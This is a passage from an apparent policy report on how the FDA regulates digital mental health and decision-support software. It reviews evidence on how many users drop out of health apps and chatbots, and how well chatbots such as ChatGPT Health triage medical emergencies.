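The FDA relaxed its position most on the third criterion. Software that gives a single recommendation normally fails it, because the FDA regards a lone answer as closer to an instruction than to support. Under the January guidance the software is still legally a device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This policy can cover a program that recommends one antibiotic for a doctor to consider. The law firm Covington, in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), points out that the FDA leaves open how developers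 should judge when a single recommendation is "clinically appropriate".

According to the National Law Review, the FDA also no longer holds that software fails the third criterion, and is therefore a device, because it supports time-critical decisions. The revisions also loosened some positions that the agency had defended a year earlier when it rejected a petition against them, according to the same article. On 29 January the FDA reissued the guidance to delete leftover references to the old rule. Dropping the rule probably has little practical effect, because urgency still makes software fail the fourth criterion. A clinician in a hurry has no time to check the software's reasoning, so a program that raises an alarm for sepsis is still a device.

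This guidance addresses delayed care only in a limited form. The FDA notes that automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, can lead a clinician not to act because the software gave no prompt. In that case, the patient has already reached a clinician. One of the FDA's examples of a single recommendation is a program that assigns people with chronic low back pain either to conservative management or to a spine specialist, with a health professional reviewing and acting on the result. The reviewer is the FDA's safeguard and can catch a wrong assignment, but would have no reason to notice a patient who was correctly assigned to exercises, felt dismissed and never came back.

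### The older risk matrix

An earlier international scheme classified software by how ill the patient was as well as by what the software did. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators that includes the FDA, published it in 2014. It has four categories, from I for the lowest impact to IV for the highest:

| Patient's situation | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives clinical management | Software informs clinical management |
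|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Not serious | II | I | I |

The columns show how important the software's information is to a medical decision. Software that detects a stroke belongs in category IV, while a program that gives background information on a mild rash belongs in category I. The FDA still refers readers to the IMDRF document for more on risk, but it does not use the categories to decide which decision support software counts as a device.

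Like the EU's exemption for minor tasks, the matrix gives weight to a product's influence on decisions, so dropout would not move a product into a higher category. But its rows account for the seriousness of the patient's condition, which the wellness test leaves out. Dropout is worse when the patient has a critical illness than when the complaint is mild, and a regulator using the matrix would start from that difference. Under the wellness test, a relaxation app gets the same answers to the three safety questions whether its users are mostly healthy or mostly in crisis.

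### What the FDA counts once it reviews a product

The FDA has a class of prescription software called computerised behavioural therapy devices, which treat psychiatric disorders. At an advisory meeting in November 2025, an FDA official listed the risks the agency had identified for them: "ineffective treatment, leading to worsening condition", software failure leading to delayed access, and misuse of the device (Scott, 2025, *FDA Perspective*). To control the risk of ineffective treatment, the maker has to supply clinical performance data as well as test its software and label it properly.

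The FDA does count the harm of care that fails to help or comes late, but only for products it reviews. The risk of delay on Scott's list comes from software that breaks down, so it doesn't cover people who abandon software that works. The first risk, care that fails to help, is broader. If many people stop using an app, a clinical trial that counts everyone who was given it will show a smaller benefit, so dropout can affect the FDA's judgement even though the list doesn't mention it separately.

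Scott records that one authorised product, reSET-O, is intended to increase the retention of patients with opioid use disorder in outpatient treatment, alongside medication and other support. Its maker had to give the FDA evidence about how many patients stay in treatment, which the makers of booking lines and stress apps do not have to do.

The agency has also recognised that software can harm people by upsetting them. Scott lists frustration and emotional reactions, along with headaches and seizures, among the possible harms of games and similar digital therapies for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The FDA's *Classification of the Digital Therapy Device for Attention Deficit Hyperactivity Disorder* (2024) puts these products in class II, the middle of three device classes, which requires makers to meet special controls.

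Patients can also lose care by giving up a better treatment for the software, and the labelling rules for behavioural therapy devices address this. The regulation, which FindLaw reproduces in *Computerized behavioral therapy device for psychiatric disorders* (2025), requires warnings that the device is not a standalone therapy and does not replace the patient's medication. A relaxation app needs no such warning, though some of its users will be taking medication for depression.

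There is a fair argument for treating prescription software for depression differently from a relaxation app. A patient who is prescribed the software relies on it as treatment and may forgo something else, while a person who downloads a relaxation app has usually given up nothing. If most users of wellness apps are healthy, requiring clinical trials would cost a great deal and protect few people. But the FDA's test depends on what the maker claims, not on who uses the product, so the agency would not find out if most users were ill. The argument therefore depends on how many people with a disorder use wellness apps in place of treatment, and how many would otherwise have sought treatment.

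### Generative AI for mental health

The question became more pressing when people began to discuss their mental health with chatbots that run on generative AI, which produces new text in reply to each message. The FDA put it to its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, on 6 November 2025. Scott's presentation gave examples of what could go wrong. A chatbot might miss a suicidal crisis, or mistake a physical illness for a psychological one, so that the illness goes untreated. A patient might also not follow a clinician's treatment plan, which could lead to worsening symptoms or suicide. Scott suggested crisis plans and automatic detection of emergencies to address missed suicidal crises, and left question marks beside the other two hazards for the committee to discuss.

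According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Guidance from the Digital Health Advisory Committee on AI Considerations*, experts at the meeting called for a distinction between products that people obtain for themselves and prescription products with clinical oversight. They also wanted a clearer line between medical devices and wellness products. Two months later the FDA revised its wellness guidance. The revision gave more detail about wearables that estimate blood pressure and similar measurements but did not include an example of a chatbot.

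As of 29 September 2026, the FDA's list of authorised AI devices had 1,614 entries, and none was a generative AI product for a mental health condition. Moen (2026), in *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, a tracker published by the app company Veisund, reports that no guidance on digital mental health had followed the meeting. In July 2026 the FDA cleared Motivista, a prescription digital therapy for some symptoms of schizophrenia, but it is not conversational AI. A chatbot for lonely or anxious people can still reach the public without review if its maker does not claim that it treats a disorder. The FDA's classification of such chatbots does not show how well they respond to people who are ill.

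In December 2025, after the meeting, the FDA announced a broader digital health pilot called TEMPO. Makers of certain devices can ask the agency not to enforce requirements such as premarket authorisation while they collect data on how their products perform in practice. Depression is among the eligible conditions. The FDA's *TEMPO Digital Health Devices Pilot* ties participation to a Medicare and Medicaid programme that makes recurring payments for managing a patient's condition. The pilot could produce useful evidence on dropout if the data include patients who stop using a product.

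In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and asked for comments by 19 October. The agency stresses that the paper is not guidance and changes no policy. In *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance, describes a proposal to rate each function on two scales. One scale is how independently the function acts, from offering general information to treating a patient without supervision, and the other is how serious the consequences of relying on an incorrect output would be. Advice about whether to go to hospital with chest pain would rank high even though it is only information, and adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the rating.

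Dropout would not raise a product's rating on the second scale either, but the proposed testing would cover some plausible reasons for people to leave. Innolitics reports that the FDA would consider empathy, coercive language, and how well a product serves people with different accents, dialects and levels of literacy. Evaluators would count both missed and unnecessary emergency referrals as failures, and would mark down a product that refuses too many legitimate requests. All of this would apply only to devices, though, not to the administrative and lifestyle software that Congress excluded.

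### The argument over lighter rules

The FDA's main reasons are innovation and access. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) quotes a video released with the January guidances, in which Commissioner Marty Makary said they would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI. The FDA also supports wider access to decision support for patients and caregivers, though it still classes that software as a device. In the agency's August announcement (FDA, 2026), Michelle Tarver, the head of its device centre, said she wants an approach that protects patients while advancing innovation.

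Delayed access deserves as much weight as the concern about dropout. If review keeps a helpful app off the market for two years, some people go without help during that time, and they are as hard to count as the callers who hang up. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, responding to the August paper in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), warns that a framework "poorly calibrated, in either direction" could delay patients' access to useful tools. The Chamber represents device makers, who would save money under lighter rules, but that doesn't make its point wrong.

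Some objections concern how the FDA made the January changes. Gonzalez and Newberger, who write for a blog on FDA law, call it unusual that the agency did not seek public comment before making revisions of this size. In *FDA's Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies*, the law firm Honigman says that talk of sweeping deregulation is overstated, because the changes add flexibility in certain areas and leave most of the older policy in place. That seems right for the people this inquiry concerns, since Congress had already excluded booking lines and lifestyle apps in 2016. By contrast, the discussion paper drew more than 500 submissions with competing advice, according to *GenAI*, from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS).

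Innolitics supports an idea that the FDA raises in the paper, which is to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The company argues that monitoring catches failures that no earlier study could predict. Monitoring would also be better than earlier studies at detecting dropout, which depends on how people react to a product in ordinary use. But the options Innolitics describes are repeated benchmark tests, checks for changes in performance, and reviews of a sample of real inputs and outputs by clinicians, who would see only that the messages had stopped when they read an abandoned conversation.

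The FDA has waived review before while keeping a safeguard against patients going without care. In April 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, it temporarily let makers of software for psychiatric disorders skip premarket notification. *FDA Issues COVID-19 Policy for Certain Digital Health Solutions* (Covington, 2020) lists the conditions, which included testing the software, telling patients in the labelling to contact a physician before using it, and showing a prompt with the same advice that users had to acknowledge. The safeguard was weak, because a user could tap the prompt and never call anyone. But it applied to people who had not yet seen a doctor, and the FDA imposed it without requiring a clinical trial.

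## How many people stop using digital health tools, and does stopping harm them?

In trials of apps for depression and anxiety, about one person in five drops out before the final questionnaire. Most people who find such an app on their own stop using it within two weeks. Some people stop because they feel better and others because they were disappointed with the app, but hardly any studies have followed them long enough to learn whether they got worse or looked for help elsewhere.

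Many of these tools are wellness apps that the FDA does not review. Digital health tools are also among the few automated services where anyone has tried to count how many users quit, mostly in mental health, so they are a better test of the concern about dropout than booking lines.

### Leaving a study and leaving a tool

Researchers use "attrition" for two different events, which Eysenbach (2005) separated in *The Law of Attrition*. In "dropout attrition", people leave the study, usually by no longer returning its questionnaires. In "nonusage attrition", they stop using the tool, whether or not they still answer questions about it. Eysenbach's law is that in any trial of an online health tool, a substantial proportion of people will do one or the other, as he observed. People who never open the tool need a separate count.

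Course completion rates and questionnaire response rates can differ widely. *Improving Adherence and Clinical Outcomes in Self-Guided Internet Treatment* (2013) compared an online course for anxiety and depression with and without automated emails. Of the people who got the emails, 58.0% finished the five lessons within eight weeks, against 35.8% of the others. The two groups were almost equally likely to answer the questionnaires after treatment (84.0% and 86.8%), so response rates alone would not have shown that the emails affected dropout.

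Eysenbach's best-known example is MoodGYM, an online programme for depression with five modules. In a trial, 41 of 182 participants (22.5%) completed all five. When the programme was open to anyone on the internet, 97 of 19,607 (0.5%) did. Eysenbach attributed much of the gap to "push factors", such as research assistants who remind participants to continue.

He also suspected that researchers played down high dropout, or did not publish their results, because they saw their studies as failures. Later work supports him. In *Dropout rates in clinical trials of smartphone apps for depressive symptoms* (2020), Torous, Lipschitz and colleagues pooled 18 trials and found that 26.2% of people dropped out, or 47.8% after adjusting for trials that were probably missing from the literature.

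### What the trials find

Claudia Liu of Deakin University in Australia and her colleagues published a more recent count in *JAMA Psychiatry* in November 2025, pooling 79 randomised trials of apps for depression and anxiety. The table gives their results as AJMC's *Addressing Uptake, Adherence, and Attrition in Mental Health Apps* (2025) reported them.

| What the researchers counted | Pooled result | 95% prediction interval |
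|---|---|---|
| Opened the app at least once (uptake) | 92.4% | 48.4% to 99.4% |
| Did the minimum that the trial required (adherence) | 61.8% | 53.2% to 69.7% |
| Missed the assessment after treatment | 18.6% | 2.4% to 68.3% |
| Missed a later follow-up | 28.4% | 3.0% to 83.7% |

A prediction interval is the range in which the result of a new, similar trial would probably fall. The next trial could therefore lose anywhere from almost none to two-thirds of its participants, so the average of 18.6% is a poor guide to any particular app.

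The adherence figure is less certain than it looks. Only a quarter of the trials reported adherence, according to Psychiatric News' *Smartphone Apps for Anxiety, Depression Show High Uptake, Moderate Adherence* (2025), and those with low adherence may have been less likely to report it. Valentine, Hinton and colleagues (2025) also found incomplete reporting in *A meta-analysis of persuasive design, engagement, and efficacy in 92 RCTs*. Only 76% of the 119 app studies they reviewed gave any data on how much people used the app, and these used 25 different measures. Valentine and colleagues concluded that nobody could yet calculate an overall rate.

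Excess dropout is measured against the service that the app replaced. Liu and colleagues, quoted in HCPLive's *Mental Health Apps Gain High Uptake but Struggle With Adherence, Retention* (2025), put attrition at about 17% in trials of face-to-face psychotherapy and 15% to 30% in drug trials. They conclude that dropout "is not unique to apps". If an app replaced a therapist and both had their average dropout rates, excess dropout would be under two percentage points.

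That comparison is uncertain. If the 17% counts patients who left therapy, it is better compared with the 38% who did not do the minimum on their app than with the 18.6% who missed a questionnaire. Estimates of therapy dropout also vary widely. *Guided Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Adult Depression and Anxiety*, a study of a Danish clinic, cites a review of 152 studies in which an average of 46.9% of patients dropped out of face-to-face therapy. Many apps would have negative excess dropout compared with that figure.

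Comparisons with control groups in the app trials are inconclusive too. People with an app were 1.49 times as likely to leave as people on a waiting list, but the prediction interval runs from 0.34 to 6.48. A waiting list is also an odd comparison because people on it may stay to get the app at the end, as *Effectiveness of a Mobile App Intervention for Anxiety and Depression Symptoms* suggests of its own participants. Liu and colleagues found no meaningful difference in dropout between app groups and other kinds of control group.

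Digital programmes for drug use may even lose fewer people than control groups do. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Prevalence of Dropout and Influencing Factors in Digital Psychosocial Intervention Trials* that 22% of people in the digital groups had left by the end of treatment, compared with 26% in the control groups. Both figures are very uncertain, and by the longest follow-up about 28% of each group had left.

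As with other apps, people drop out of chatbot trials. *Attrition in Conversational Agent–Delivered Mental Health Interventions* (2024) pooled 41 randomised trials, in which 21.84% of the people assigned to a chatbot left before the final assessment. The figure was 18.05% in trials of up to eight weeks and 26.59% in longer ones. In the longer trials, people with a chatbot were somewhat more likely to leave than people in the control groups, but in the shorter trials the difference could have been due to chance.

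The chatbots in the 2024 review are old, though. The search for trials ended in June 2022, before ChatGPT, and 29 of the 41 programs followed fixed rules. About a third of the trials tested Deprexis, a web program that simulates a dialogue, or a program based on it. A generative chatbot that can respond to anything might hold people's attention for longer or put them off sooner, and we can't tell which from this review.

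### Whether a person at the other end helps

People seem to stay in trials longer when a human is involved. According to The Mental Elf's *Exploring drop-out rates*, a blog post on the 2020 review, 11.7% of participants left trials of depression apps that included feedback from a real person, compared with 34% for apps without it. Liu and colleagues also found lower attrition in trials with some human contact, but the only explanation they offer is a possible sense of accountability and connection. In the chatbot review, longer trials lost about a fifth of participants when the chatbot came with human support and a third when it did not. Shorter trials showed no such benefit, and the difference disappeared when the reviewers combined all 41 trials.

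These comparisons all set one group of trials against another rather than randomly assigning people to human support, so the trials with a human involved may have differed in other ways, such as how ill their participants were. Support also does not seem to make the apps more effective, as Valentine and colleagues found about the same improvement in symptoms with and without it.

The evidence on the automated emails is stronger in this respect because the researchers randomly assigned who received them. The emails cut the share of people who gave up before the third lesson from 34% to 11%, without extra work from a therapist. Automation can therefore reduce dropout as well as cause it, and a rule requiring a human in every tool could miss less labor-intensive ways to keep people.

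Participants had some kind of human contact, even if only a phone call from a researcher, in 78.5% of the trials that Liu and colleagues pooled. Ordinary users who download an app tested in such a trial may never hear from anyone, so its provider could honestly report the trial's dropout rate and still give buyers a figure that is much too low for ordinary use.

### Ordinary use

Outside trials, how many people keep using a tool depends heavily on how they came to it. When a health service refers patients to online therapy and supports them through it, about as many stay as in trials. *Effects of Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy in Routine Care*, which pooled studies of patients in ordinary treatment, found that 73.0% of those accepted for online therapy started it, and that 61.3% of participants completed every part. At the Danish clinic, 38.3% of patients with depression and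 60.1% of patients with anxiety did not complete the course, but the clinic used a strict definition of completion that required more than 80% of the modules.

Many people who have not been referred to a digital health tool never start using it. *Posttreatment Attrition and Its Predictors, Attrition Bias, and Treatment Efficacy* describes an Australian website that offered online treatment between 2009 and 2012 to 9,394 people whose questionnaire answers indicated an anxiety disorder. Only 3,880 accepted and began. Some of the others may have been right not to start, since the website advised people whose main problem was not anxiety to seek help elsewhere. *The Use and Effectiveness of Mobile Apps for Depression* reports a fully remote trial in which 57.9% of the people assigned to one of two apps never downloaded it, and no such advice explains that result.

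The lowest retention figures are for apps that people pick from a store. Valentine and colleagues cite a 2019 review of popular mental health apps by Baumel and others, which found that 3.9% of users were still engaged by day 15 and 3.3% by day 30. Liu and colleagues note that uptake outside trials has been as low as 2% in some countries. Comparable figures are still scarce for generative AI chatbots, which may now be the mental health tools people try most readily.

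The gap in dropout between real-world studies and trials is smaller for physical illness. *Rates of Attrition and Dropout in App-Based Interventions for Chronic Disease* reports that 49% of people dropped out in real-world studies and 40% in trials, but results varied so much between studies that the difference could be due to chance.

An app that loses 96% of its users in a fortnight has not necessarily harmed them. The small fall between day 15 and day 30 fits what Eysenbach called an L-shaped curve, where most people leave almost at once and a steady group remains. He thought that in such cases many of those who left were the wrong users. The retention figure does not distinguish between someone who downloads a stress app out of curiosity and deletes it the next day, losing a few minutes, and a depressed person who would otherwise have seen a doctor and may have lost months.

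### Why people stop

Helen Christensen, who had studied MoodGYM, objected early on to treating every departure as a failure. In *The Law of Attrition Revisited* (2006), she and Mackinnon argue that many young people do not recognise "lousy feelings" as depression or anxiety. A brief visit to a website may give them a name for the problem, which may be all they need from it. Christensen and Mackinnon borrow the term "e-attainers" for people who leave once they have what they came for. The formula for counting people harmed should exclude them because they no longer need the service.

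For *Dropout From an Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Intervention for Adults With Depression*, Lawler, Earley and colleagues (2021) interviewed 15 patients who had left an NHS online therapy programme early. Five felt ready to leave because they had got what they needed. Eight left for negative reasons, such as being in the wrong frame of mind or finding that online therapy did not suit them, and one of these eight called it "a tick box exercise". The other two did not explain why they left.

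But the two groups' experiences overlapped. At least five of the eight who left for negative reasons also said that their symptoms had improved, and one thought the programme had been a good starting point. A few of the eight felt that the content had made their symptoms worse or that their human supporter did not care. None of those who felt ready to leave reported either problem.

Two other studies of web treatment found that fewer people left satisfied. In *Attrition in Web-Based Treatment for Problem Drinkers*, 61 of the 79 people who left a trial early gave a reason. Eleven were satisfied with their improvement, 17 were dissatisfied with the treatment and 22 had personal reasons unrelated to it. In *Web-Based Treatment Program Using Intensive Therapeutic Contact for Patients With Eating Disorders*, 23 of the 76 people who left gave a reason, and only two were satisfied with their results.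 Ten disliked either the treatment or doing it over the internet.

Recovery accounts for under a tenth to over a third of the explained departures in these three studies, and most departures elsewhere are unexplained. In *Internet-Delivered Interpersonal Psychotherapy Versus Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, 96% of the people who left gave no reason. People who do give a reason are probably not typical. Lawler and colleagues chose patients who had finished at least one module, and considered how reliably they had answered the research team's calls. The NHS service had already screened out anyone at risk of suicide or self-harm. A patient who logged in once, felt worse and stopped answering the phone could not have been among the 15. Some of the researchers also worked with SilverCloud Health, which developed the programme.

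The evidence is mixed on whether the people who leave are more ill than the people who stay, which is what Deshpande and Li found for disability benefits when offices closed. In the trial where 96% gave no reason, the people who left had slightly higher depression scores, by 1.26 points on average. In the trial run entirely remotely, people with more severe depression and anxiety used the app less, but people with more disability in daily life used it more. The chatbot review found no personal characteristic that reliably predicted who would leave.

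### What happens afterwards

Some of the more encouraging evidence comes from the Danish clinic. Patients who did not complete their online therapy still improved by a moderate to large amount on average, which suggests that some stopped because they were satisfied. But the study had no untreated group, and people tend to seek treatment when they feel at their worst, so many would have improved anyway. Some patients could also have got worse even though the average improved.

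Evidence on whether people seek help again is thinner. Li and colleagues cite a finding that only 48% of people who drop out early from treatment for drug problems seek help again. If the same is true of digital tools, the last term of the formula, the share who find no other route, would be around a half, which is worrying. But the figure is not specific to digital treatment, and no comparison shows how many of the same people would have sought help if they had never started. Dropping out may have discouraged those who didn't return, or they may have been reluctant to get help in the first place.

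There is hardly any direct evidence on discouragement itself. According to the market research firm EMARKETER's *AI will power the next phase of health app growth*, an October 2025 study in the *British Journal of Health Psychology* found that many users of fitness apps felt ashamed of logging unhealthy foods or discouraged by goals they could not reach. Those feelings could plausibly lead some people to give up on the app, but the finding does not show that they then gave up on exercise or avoided their doctor.

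### How a good average can hide harm

Valentine and colleagues found that apps improve mental health by an average of 0.43 standard deviations compared with control groups. This moderate effect would put the typical app user ahead of about two-thirds of the control group. A reader might reasonably ask how apps that help on average could harm the people who stop using them.

The average result in a trial can improve while some people get worse. Suppose 1,000 people in a trial receive an app. Of these, 700 keep using it and improve by 5 points on a depression scale, while 300 stop using it, feel discouraged and get 2 points worse. The control group improves by 2 points, as people often do with time. The average improvement with the app is 2.9 points, which is 0.9 points more than in the control group, so the trial is a success.

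The researchers would probably see even less than this, because people who give up on an app often stop returning questionnaires too. Their result then depends on what they assume about the missing 300.

| Treatment of the 300 who stopped | Average improvement with the app | Advantage over the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Their real scores are known | 2.9 points | 0.9 points |
| They count as unchanged | 3.5 points | 1.5 points |
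| They are left out | 5.0 points | 3.0 points |

Leaving out the 300 people who left more than triples the apparent benefit. To avoid this, most trials now include everyone assigned to a group in the analysis and estimate the missing scores. Christensen and Mackinnon explain that the usual statistical models assume that the data already collected account for why people left. If the 300 looked like everybody else when the trial began, such a model would estimate about the same improvement for them as for the people who stayed, and the result would again be close to 5 points. Eysenbach preferred the cautious assumption that everyone who leaves does badly or stays the same. In this example, even assuming that they stayed the same would overstate the benefit.

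Even if researchers traced all 300 and found them 2 points worse, they would not know whether stopping had caused it. The 300 may have stopped because they were already getting worse. A proper comparison would need the people in the control group who would have given up on the app if they had been offered it, and nobody can identify them.

The complier average causal effect is a statistical estimate of how much a treatment helps the people who take it. The method usually assumes that being offered a treatment has no effect on people who don't take it up, which rules out any harm to those people by assumption. *Digital therapeutics for mental health* notes that there is no general agreement on how to handle people who barely use a tool. Two trials of the same app could therefore reach different answers without either making a mistake.

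Even the average effects are uncertain for the most serious outcomes. Valentine and colleagues found that apps had no significant effect on suicide and self-harm, but only a few trials had measured these outcomes.

### A trial that followed everyone

One large American trial avoided the problem of missing questionnaires. In *Effect of offering care management or online dialectical behavior therapy skills training*, Simon, Shortreed and colleagues (2022) studied 18,882 outpatients at four health systems who had reported frequent suicidal thoughts on a routine questionnaire. One group continued with usual care. In addition to usual care, the second group was offered care management, in which staff contacted patients to assess their risk and arrange follow-up. The third was offered usual care plus online training in dialectical behaviour therapy, which teaches skills for coping with strong emotions,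 with encouraging messages from a coach.

The researchers assigned patients to groups automatically, before anyone had agreed to take part, so people who ignored the invitation were still counted. According to the trial's protocol, *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt*, they took outcomes from medical, insurance and death records, so patients who lost interest after one lesson stayed in the results even if they didn't return a form.

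The rate of self-harm over 18 months was 29% higher in the group offered online training than in the usual-care group, according to Physician's Weekly. The uncertainty range is 2% to 64%, so the true increase could be very small. The estimates were also higher for severe self-harm (34%) and for a broader definition of self-harm (17%), but both differences could be due to chance. Care management made no significant difference.

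This trial is the closest thing to evidence that a low-intensity digital tool can leave people worse off, but it tested the effect of offering a programme, not of giving one up. The Suicide Prevention Resource Center's summary, *Outreach Programs vs. Usual Care for Self-Harm Prevention*, lists low engagement among the trial's limitations. People may have tried the training, found it useless and lost hope, but low engagement is equally consistent with harm from the lessons themselves, or from an invitation that reminded people of their suicidal thoughts. The invitation is a little less likely to be the cause, because staff also contacted the care management group about their risk, and that group had no clear increase in self-harm. *Feasibility, Acceptability, and Potential Efficacy of a Self-Guided Internet-Delivered Dialectical Behavior Therapy* cites a discussion that blamed the result partly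 on poor implementation of the programme.

Simon and colleagues found no benefit from these particular low-intensity programmes, but said their results "do not argue against systematic efforts" to identify and address suicide risk (quoted in Psychiatric News, 2022). Both programmes were added to usual care, and every patient had access to specialist mental health services. People who download an app because they cannot get an appointment have no such care when they stop using it, and no comparable trial has followed them.

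## What happens when a chatbot is a sick person's first contact?

A chatbot can fail a sick person if it gives wrong advice, if the person leaves out information it needs, or if the person leaves the conversation or doesn't act on the advice. Since early 2026 researchers have tested the advice many times, mostly on written cases, and newer models recognise most emergencies. Researchers have done much less work on what people tell a chatbot, and very little on who gives up on one. But in English mental health services, a chatbot that helps people refer themselves for therapy seems to have brought in patients whom the older routes missed.

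Many people now ask a chatbot before they ask a doctor, although no health service gave chatbots that role. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) cites a US poll in which 32% of adults had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional.

### The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a part of ChatGPT for health questions, on 7 January 2026, and a team at Mount Sinai in New York began testing it two days later. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), by Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, tested it on 30 medical scenarios, from a sore throat to an asthma attack. Each scenario had one version with only symptoms and history, and another that added results such as blood tests and heart rate. The team then made 16 variations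 of each of these 60 cases by changing the patient's race and gender, adding a friend or relative who played down the symptoms, or mentioning an obstacle to getting care, which produced 960 responses.

ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four answers: stay at home, see a doctor in the next few weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three physicians had already used published guidelines to agree on the right answer for each vignette. ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than needed (under-triage) in 51.6% of its responses to emergencies, and more urgent care than needed (over-triage) in 64.8% of its responses about people who could safely have stayed at home.

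ChatGPT Health's advice could change when a relative played down the symptoms. In borderline cases, where the physicians accepted either of two neighbouring answers, it departed from its usual answer 13.3% of the time when somebody had done this and 3.3% of the time otherwise. About half of all these changes were towards less urgent care.

The researchers were most concerned about a banner that links users to a suicide crisis line, which appeared for only four of 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts. In one scenario, the patient had thought of a suicide method. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the vignette gave only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when the researchers added normal laboratory results.

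OpenAI states that ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment, and both the EU and the FDA start from such statements of intended use when they classify software. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that it still serves as a triage tool for the many people who consult it.

### Two emergencies behind the 52%

The 51.6% comes from 64 of the 960 responses, because only four of the 60 vignettes were clear emergencies. Two were versions of an asthma attack that an inhaler had only partly relieved, and two were versions of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. A referee for *Nature Medicine* questioned the small number, and in response the team also tested four textbook emergencies. The table gives the number of under-triaged responses.

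| Emergency | With test results | Symptoms and history only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and torn aorta | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. Including the four textbook emergencies lowers the rate from 51.6% to 17.2%. Neither figure estimates how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in ordinary use, because both depend on which emergencies the researchers chose. The same referee noted in the published review file that the 16 variations barely affected the triage, so the team had not really tested the system 960 times.

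The asthma error is still worrying. In one explanation, ChatGPT Health noted that the patient's raised carbon dioxide was an early sign of poor breathing, but then treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. Its advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours would also send someone with worsening asthma to a surgery's booking line, where they could be delayed again.

Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) says about 40 million people a day were using ChatGPT Health. But Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) appeared two days before ChatGPT Health launched, so the figure must describe ChatGPT as a whole. OpenAI told Medical Economics that only a limited number of users had access to ChatGPT Health and that the company was still improving the model before a broader release.

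OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower also objected to the method, telling Healthcare Brew (2026) that the test was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". The company has a point, because the researchers' prompt demanded a single letter from A to D and told ChatGPT Health to choose even if it would normally ask a question first. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that the error rate is probably a lower bound, since real patients' descriptions are messier and less complete than a physician's vignette. Either side could be right, because ChatGPT Health may also ask questions when a patient writes an unclear description. The journal's editors asked for data on actual use, but the team had none.

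### Newer models and other ways of asking

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues tested six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the original 60 vignettes. They changed the wording of the question and the form of the answer separately. For the patient's wording, an AI model rewrote each vignette as a patient might put it, without adding or removing facts, and a physician checked the result. The table shows how often the models under-triaged the same four emergency vignettes.

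| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 35.4% |
| Patient's | One letter | 20.8% |
| Patient's | Free text | 50.0% |

The highest rate is close to the original headline figure, but the errors behind it are milder than they sound. Every free-text answer that counted as under-triage told the patient to be seen the same day. Two AI judges, which had to place that advice on the four-level scale, scored it as "within 24 to 48 hours". A physician who reviewed 23 of the free-text answers rated 20 of them clinically safe. The physician also disagreed that the asthma patient clearly belonged in an emergency department, so some of the errors attributed to AI reflect disagreement between doctors.

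The answer format does not always shift the results in the same direction. In a separate test of another asthma case, three models recommended emergency care in all 25 of their free-text answers, but chose the emergency option between zero and six times out of 25 when they had to answer with a letter. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had concluded in an earlier version of the paper that natural conversation improves the models' triage, but they withdrew that as a general claim after the second set of results. They also concede that their design cannot fully separate changes in the advice from changes in how the judges score it.

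Their most useful finding may be that 60% of the free-text answers made emergency care conditional on something the patient had to check or report. For ketoacidosis, the typical advice was to check glucose and ketones at once, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not take them. That is sensible advice for someone who has a meter, understands the instruction and follows it. But a patient might read only as far as "check your glucose", find no meter in the house and go to bed without getting care. A test that scores a single reply cannot measure how often that happens.

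Newer models also do fairly well on psychiatric emergencies. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, found under-triage in 23 of 415 emergency trials, or 5.5%, with an uncertainty range of 1.8% to 15.9%. Of all wrong answers, 97% recommended more urgent care than the case needed. Over-triage is safer for the patient, but it sends people to crowded emergency departments unnecessarily. Hua and colleagues compare it to the alarm fatigue of hospital staff who hear too many false alarms. Someone who waited six hours on a chatbot's advice and went home with a painkiller might ignore the next warning, though neither test measured this.

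Weilnhammer and colleagues gave the chatbots messages that contained every fact needed to judge the urgency. The messages had a median length of 564 words, and few people in a crisis would write that much.

### What people leave out

Even a chatbot that reasons perfectly can underestimate how urgently someone needs care if that person tells it too little. The University of Würzburg's *Medical Information Provided to AI Is Often Incomplete* (2026) describes an experiment on this by Moritz Reis, Wilfried Kunde and colleagues, published in *Nature Health*. They asked 500 people to write symptom reports for an unusual headache and a flu-like illness. Some participants believed an AI chatbot would read their reports, and others believed a doctor would.

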